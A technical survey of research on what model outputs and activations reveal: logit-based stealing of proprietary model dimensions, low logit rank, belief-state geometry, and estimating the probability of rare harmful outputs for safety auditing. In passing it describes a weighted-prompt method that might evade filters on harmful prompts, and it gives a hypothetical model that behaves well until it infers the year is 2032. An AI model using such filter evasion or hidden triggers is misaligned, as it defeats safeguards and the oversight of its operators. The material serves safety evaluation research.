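Output probabilities reveal some facts about the inside of a model. A model of width d can produce logits in at most d independent directions, however large its vocabulary is, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. For example, if a model has width 1 and its unembedding rows for tokens A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, its logits are always a multiple of (2, 1, 0). The log-odds of A against B therefore always equal the log-odds of B against C.

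In 2024, two groups used this to study commercial models whose designs were secret. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected complete output distributions for many prompts, took the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracted their mean. Each resulting vector adds a dimension until there are as many vectors as the model's width, and any further vector is a linear combination of those already collected. They estimated from the singular values of the matrix of these vectors that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096.

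In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire unembedding of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They could recover it only up to symmetries such as the matrix M, because nobody can tell W from WM⁻¹ using the outputs alone.

Normalisation removes some of this freedom. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that it puts all the final vectors on a sphere, if the learned scale is treated as part of the unembedding. M must then be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection) rather than any invertible matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, so an SAE that fits one version of these vectors will fit the other equally well once the same transformation is applied to the SAE.

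The bottleneck doesn't necessarily explain why a model's predictions differ from real text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared the predictions of a model of width 2,560 with the frequencies of next tokens in its training data. Logits confined to 2,560 dimensions could in principle fit those frequencies well, but the transformer's predictions didn't fit them as closely as that limit allows. The closer fit is a best case, because its vectors didn't have to be computed by a network from the text.

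The bottleneck may also interfere with learning. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the ideal correction to a model's logits across many contexts can have as many independent directions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. To a first approximation, changes to the final vectors and the unembedding can produce at most 2d of these directions in one training step.

### Low rank across many continuations

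The softmax bottleneck concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar limit over longer text. They built a matrix in which each row is a prompt and each column pairs a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is that token's logit, minus the average logit, after the model has read the prompt and the continuation.

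For one continuation, the bottleneck limits the rank of the matrix to the model's width. When the matrix covers thousands of continuations, the bottleneck alone would allow a rank as high as the number of prompts. But Golowich and colleagues found that matrices of much lower rank approximated the whole matrix well.

For OLMo-7b, an open research model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.54. If singular values fall faster than i^−0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix gets, but if they fall more slowly, high accuracy needs a rank that grows in proportion to the matrix's size. The exponent was −0.37 in the smaller OLMo-1b before training, so the low-rank structure comes from training and not from the architecture.

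A low rank means that a model's responses to one prompt are close to a weighted sum of its responses to others. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a prompt without showing it to the model during generation. At each step they gave OLMo-1b the other prompts, each followed by the text generated so far, and drew the next token from

softmax(Σ vₕ zₕ)

where zₕ is the vector of logits for prompt h and vₕ is its weight. The resulting distributions were closer to the model's own than those from an earlier training checkpoint. This worked even when the other prompts were random jumbles of tokens, although less accurately. Someone might use the method to evade filters that block harmful prompts. However, they had calculated the weights by running the model on the target prompt with other continuations. They expect that a different model could supply the weights instead, since the relationships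 between prompts were similar across models, but they did not test this.

"Low rank" is relative here. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), the average error in the logits of another small model, OLMo2-1b, fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank about a thousandfold. The paper proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a model from its logits, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster.

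If the rank were exactly r, a vector of r numbers could capture everything in a prompt that affects later logits. Golowich and colleagues proved that such a model is equivalent to a simple recurrent network that updates a vector of that size by a linear map after each token. The theorem doesn't establish where a transformer stores this information, or whether any single activation contains it.

### Beliefs about the whole future

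Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started from the activations instead. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can calculate how likely each hidden state is, and these probabilities are called the belief state.

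One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random bit. The observer doesn't know which step the sequence began at. After "01", the observer knows that the random bit comes next, because no other pair of steps can produce a 0 followed by a 1. After "10", two explanations are equally likely. Either the 0 was the random bit and a fixed 0 follows, or the 1 was the random bit and a fixed 1 follows.

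| Tokens so far | Probability that the next step is: fixed 0, fixed 1, random | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All three rows have the same next-token distribution, with a KL divergence of zero between them, but they have different belief states and different futures. With b₀, b₁ and b_R for the three probabilities in the second column,

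P(next token is 0) = b₀ + ½ b_R

P(token after it is 0) = ½ b₁ + b_R

The first formula gives the same value for every row, and the second gives a different one each time.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep such differences by fitting a linear map from activations to belief states. In one experiment, the process had three hidden states, and its belief states formed a fractal pattern. The pattern appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional final residual stream. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre, so the method did not produce the pattern from arbitrary data.

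A second process was a better test of information beyond the next token. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token distribution. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token distributions (R² = 0.31).

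No single layer contained this geometry in linear form. It appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector, and it was largely missing from the last layer, where it isn't needed to predict the next token. An SAE trained on any one layer of this model could therefore find only part of the geometry.

A model has to distinguish "01" from "10" to predict well one token later, which favors keeping track of the difference. A recurrent network has to carry that information forward in its state, but a transformer can recompute it from the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues accept that the argument is much less direct for transformers, and they mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Training thus tends to produce the linear geometry, but correct probabilities don't require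 it. The experiments didn't test whether the models use the geometry to make predictions.

### From toy processes to ordinary text

These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold only a compressed version. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) states the theory more generally, with the probability of any continuation being a linear function of the belief state, as in the two formulas above. It also cites two 2025 studies, one by Piotrowski and colleagues and one by Riechers and colleagues, as further evidence that this geometry emerges when networks train on next-token prediction.

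*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered a teacher model through a ring of eight hidden states as it wrote documents, then trained a student model on them. A linear map from the student's residual stream recovered a noisy version of the ideal observer's belief state on new documents. But R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the same eight states just as often without learning their circular order. The researchers attribute this difference to knowing which state can follow which. Much of the fit may therefore come from recognising the current state from the recent text.

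A more general result suggests that activations almost always preserve more differences between prompts than the next-token distribution requires. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts never produce the same set of last-layer vectors. GPT-2 meets these conditions, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). The result would hold even if the differences between the vectors were small and the model didn't use them.

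A feature that has no effect on the next-token distribution may still affect predictions of later tokens. For example, an SAE feature might be active only when the random bit comes next. Ablating it after "01" might leave the probabilities at 50% each, and its logit weights for both tokens could be zero. But if the next token is 1, the intact model should give a probability of 100% to a 0 after it. If ablation removes the distinction between "01" and "10", the model should give that 0 a probability of only 75%, because the 1 could also have been the fixed 1, which is followed by a random bit. The unspoken concepts that the Jacobian lens found in Claude may include similar cases.

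Another feature might have no effect because no later computation in the model uses it, like the third coordinate in the example from Marconato and colleagues. A test that measures only the next token can't distinguish the two features. To tell them apart, researchers have to keep the ablation in place, run the model on several continuations and compare the probabilities at later positions.

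## Can internal analysis estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample?

A forward pass gives the exact probability of any token after one prompt, even if that probability is 10⁻¹², and one pass over a complete text gives the probability of that text. Neither calculation shows how often a model will do something across many prompts, or across the many texts it could write in reply. If D(x) is how often prompt x occurs, and B is 1 when reply y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise,

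P(behaviour) = Σₓ D(x) Σ_y P(y | x) · B(x, y)

Each term is easy to compute, but there are far too many of them to add up.

### What sampling costs

The usual way to estimate the probability p of a behaviour is to draw N samples and count how many contain it. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 0.001 for a million samples if p is one in a billion. If the behaviour never appears in a million samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about three in a million.

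For an output with a probability of one in a billion, a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about three billion samples. One hit gives a poor estimate, though, because the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of samples and p is the output's probability. Reducing the error to 10% takes about a hundred hits, or a hundred billion samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) likewise finds that reliable estimation takes orders of magnitude more computation than detection. Rare outputs can still matter, because a widely used model answers billions of queries a day.

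### Searching for the rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to do better. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They defined the problem as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D

where M is the model, D a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and C a yes-or-no property of the output. In their experiments the model always gave its most likely token, and the property was that this token was a particular target t. All the randomness therefore came from the prompts. This probability differs from t's average softmax probability. If t gets 0.01 after every prompt and some other token always gets more, t's probability in Wu and Hilton's sense is zero.

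They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of prompt in which every token was drawn independently, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled Python code ending in a colon. For each kind, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured using about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method was limited to the computation needed for about 65,000 forward passes, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

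Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution q that makes the event common, then corrects for the change:

Pr[M(x) = t] = average over x from q of (p(x) / q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]

Here p(x) is the prompt's original probability, and the last factor is 1 if the model gives t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives t only when two particular tokens are both present, each with a probability of 0.001. If q raises each probability to 0.5, a quarter of the samples produce t. Each of these has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁶, which is the true probability of t.

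The simpler method keeps the positions independent. It raises the probability of tokens that, according to the gradient, tend to increase t's logit. It can miss interactions, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The other method uses

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(zₜ(x) / T)

where zₜ(x) is t's logit after prompt x and T sets how strongly q favours high logits. Because this formula depends on the whole prompt, the method has to sample by a random walk that changes one token at a time. It chooses the changes with a technique adapted from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

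Both methods fail if they never find a prompt that produces t. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the extreme case of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but one can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the function's output as random.

### Extrapolating from activations

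Wu and Hilton's other two methods don't need such a prompt. They run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a distribution to the results, and estimate the rare probability from its tail. The baseline fits a normal distribution to the difference between t's logit and the highest logit, then computes the probability that this difference reaches zero.

The better method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses the activation just before the unembedding. It first whitens the activations, a linear change of coordinates that makes them uncorrelated. It then splits each one into a part a along a single direction, chosen for its effect on t, and a remainder b. With n activations there are n² ways to combine one prompt's a with another's b:

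estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ makes t the top token) / n²

With 60,000 activations, this method produces 3.6 billion combinations, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. A sorting trick avoids checking each combination individually.

QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. For example, let a be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let b be 0 when a is 0 and 1 otherwise. Then a and b are uncorrelated, but a determines b. QLD would give a probability of 1/9 to the combination a = 1, b = 0, which never occurs, and 2/9 to a = 1, b = 1, which has a probability of 1/3.

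To score the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. With r for the true probability divided by the estimate,

loss = r − ln r − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the bell-curve baseline, which was barely better than guessing a constant. The simpler importance-sampling method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Hilton said in a talk a year later, *Low probability estimation* (2025), that black-box methods were still ahead. These results are weak evidence against internal analysis in general, because QLD uses only the final activation and not how the model computed it.

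The ranking also depends on how the methods are scored. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They reran the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and doesn't need the adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD became the strongest of the older methods, though it tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

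Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that reaches the rare event in stages. If s is t's logit minus the highest other logit, and the levels L₁, L₂, … rise to zero,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · …

A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages with a probability of one in ten each, and each stage is easy to sample. Instead of sampling prompts, the method samples activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. A heavy-tailed distribution worked much better than a bell curve, whose tuning loss was typically about five times as high.

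The new method outperformed QLD at all three model sizes when overestimates and underestimates counted equally on a logarithmic scale. QLD did better under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might prefer a method that errs in that direction.

The staged method's fitted distribution still treats the whitened coordinates as independent, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to poorly fitted tails. The method can also count activations that no text would produce. The benchmark's "true" values are themselves imprecise for the rarest tokens. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the value is estimated from about four hits and has a standard error of 48%.

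### Extrapolating from output probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour, without using activations. This is more informative than a single reply, because a query that produces a refusal may still have a p of 0.001. Even if p is only 0.0001 for each of 10,000 queries, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

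They converted each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share S of queries scoring above a high ψ often follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. The line implies that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it halves each time, and the riskiest query in a hundred has −log p = 16, a probability of about one in nine million. The riskiest in a thousand would then have a probability of about one in 3,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in seven. The risk could therefore look negligible in a small test just before it became substantial.

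Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a forward pass gives exactly. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten. Over that range, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also forecast how often a reply would contain useful instructions, which has to be measured by repeated sampling. For this, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

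These forecasts reach at most a thousand times beyond the test set and assume that later queries come from the same distribution. They could also miss a behaviour with a separate trigger. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. If no test query leads to that inference, the ten highest scores come from queries unrelated to the trigger, and the line fitted to them does not reflect the risk.

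*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts* extrapolates across models instead of queries. It measures failures on an interpolated model that fails often, then extends the trend back to the original model. The trend is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate rare probabilities from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

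The center reported its first large success in 2026, for plain feed-forward networks with random rather than learned weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them. The algorithm describes each layer's activations by their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution, and calculates how these change from layer to layer. For example, if a single neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output after a ReLU can be calculated directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

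A test on rare events estimated the probability that a final neuron's value exceeded 3, in networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers. Using as much computation as drawing about 5,700 samples, the method kept its relative error below 30% for probabilities down to about two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation would be less accurate than guessing zero. The method's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth, and at eight hidden layers its most detailed version was less accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

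Training creates specific departures from a bell curve that the algorithm doesn't track. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which departures matter, updated at every training step. Finding this advice is an open problem, and the networks studied so far have no attention layers.

### What a feature-based estimate would need

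SAE features might seem a natural source of such advice, but none of these works builds its estimates from them. The simplest case would be an SAE after the last layer of a model with RMSNorm. In the earlier notation, where aᵢ(t) is feature i's logit weight for token t, t is the top token if, for every other token j,

(uₜ − uⱼ) · b + Σᵢ fᵢ [aᵢ(t) − aᵢ(j)] + (uₜ − uⱼ) · ε > 0

The divisor s drops out because it doesn't affect the ranking. The estimate is the probability that all these inequalities hold for a random prompt.

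Estimating the probability of a rare token t requires the joint distribution of the feature strengths fᵢ. Suppose t is the most likely token only when three features are active together, and each is active on one prompt in a thousand. If the features are independent, the probability that all three are active is one in a billion. If the second and third are each active on half the prompts where the first is, and are independent of each other on those prompts, it is one in 4,000. Each feature's individual frequency is the same in both cases, so those frequencies can't distinguish them. The strengths matter too, because a feature's effect on the odds grows exponentially with its strength, so a single feature at an extreme strength could produce the same token as a rare combination.

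The estimate also depends on the tail of the reconstruction error ε. Suppose t falls 6 logits short on the features alone, and the error adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The error would close the gap about once in a billion prompts if it followed a bell curve, but about once in a thousand if it followed a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. Average measures such as variance explained can't distinguish these cases. The error may also be largest on the inputs that matter most, such as the malware request in scrambled capitals that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

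With an SAE at an earlier layer, the estimate must also account for how attention and the later feed-forward networks transform the features. An attribution graph doesn't capture this because it holds attention patterns fixed. Researchers could instead sample feature strengths from a fitted distribution, rebuild the activations and run the remaining layers. But attention combines information across positions, so the distribution would have to cover the features at all positions jointly, and some sampled combinations might not correspond to any real text. If the behaviour spans many tokens, each generated token also changes the features that follow.

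Importance sampling depends less on the quality of the features. According to Parulekar and Liu, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) steers a model's activations to make harmful replies common. It then samples replies from the steered model and weights each one by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the steered one. A forward pass through each model gives both probabilities exactly. An SAE feature could supply the steering direction, and the estimate would be right on average even if the feature's label were wrong or the SAE's reconstruction poor. But if steering made only one kind of harmful reply common, a limited sample would usually miss the other kinds and the estimate would be too low.
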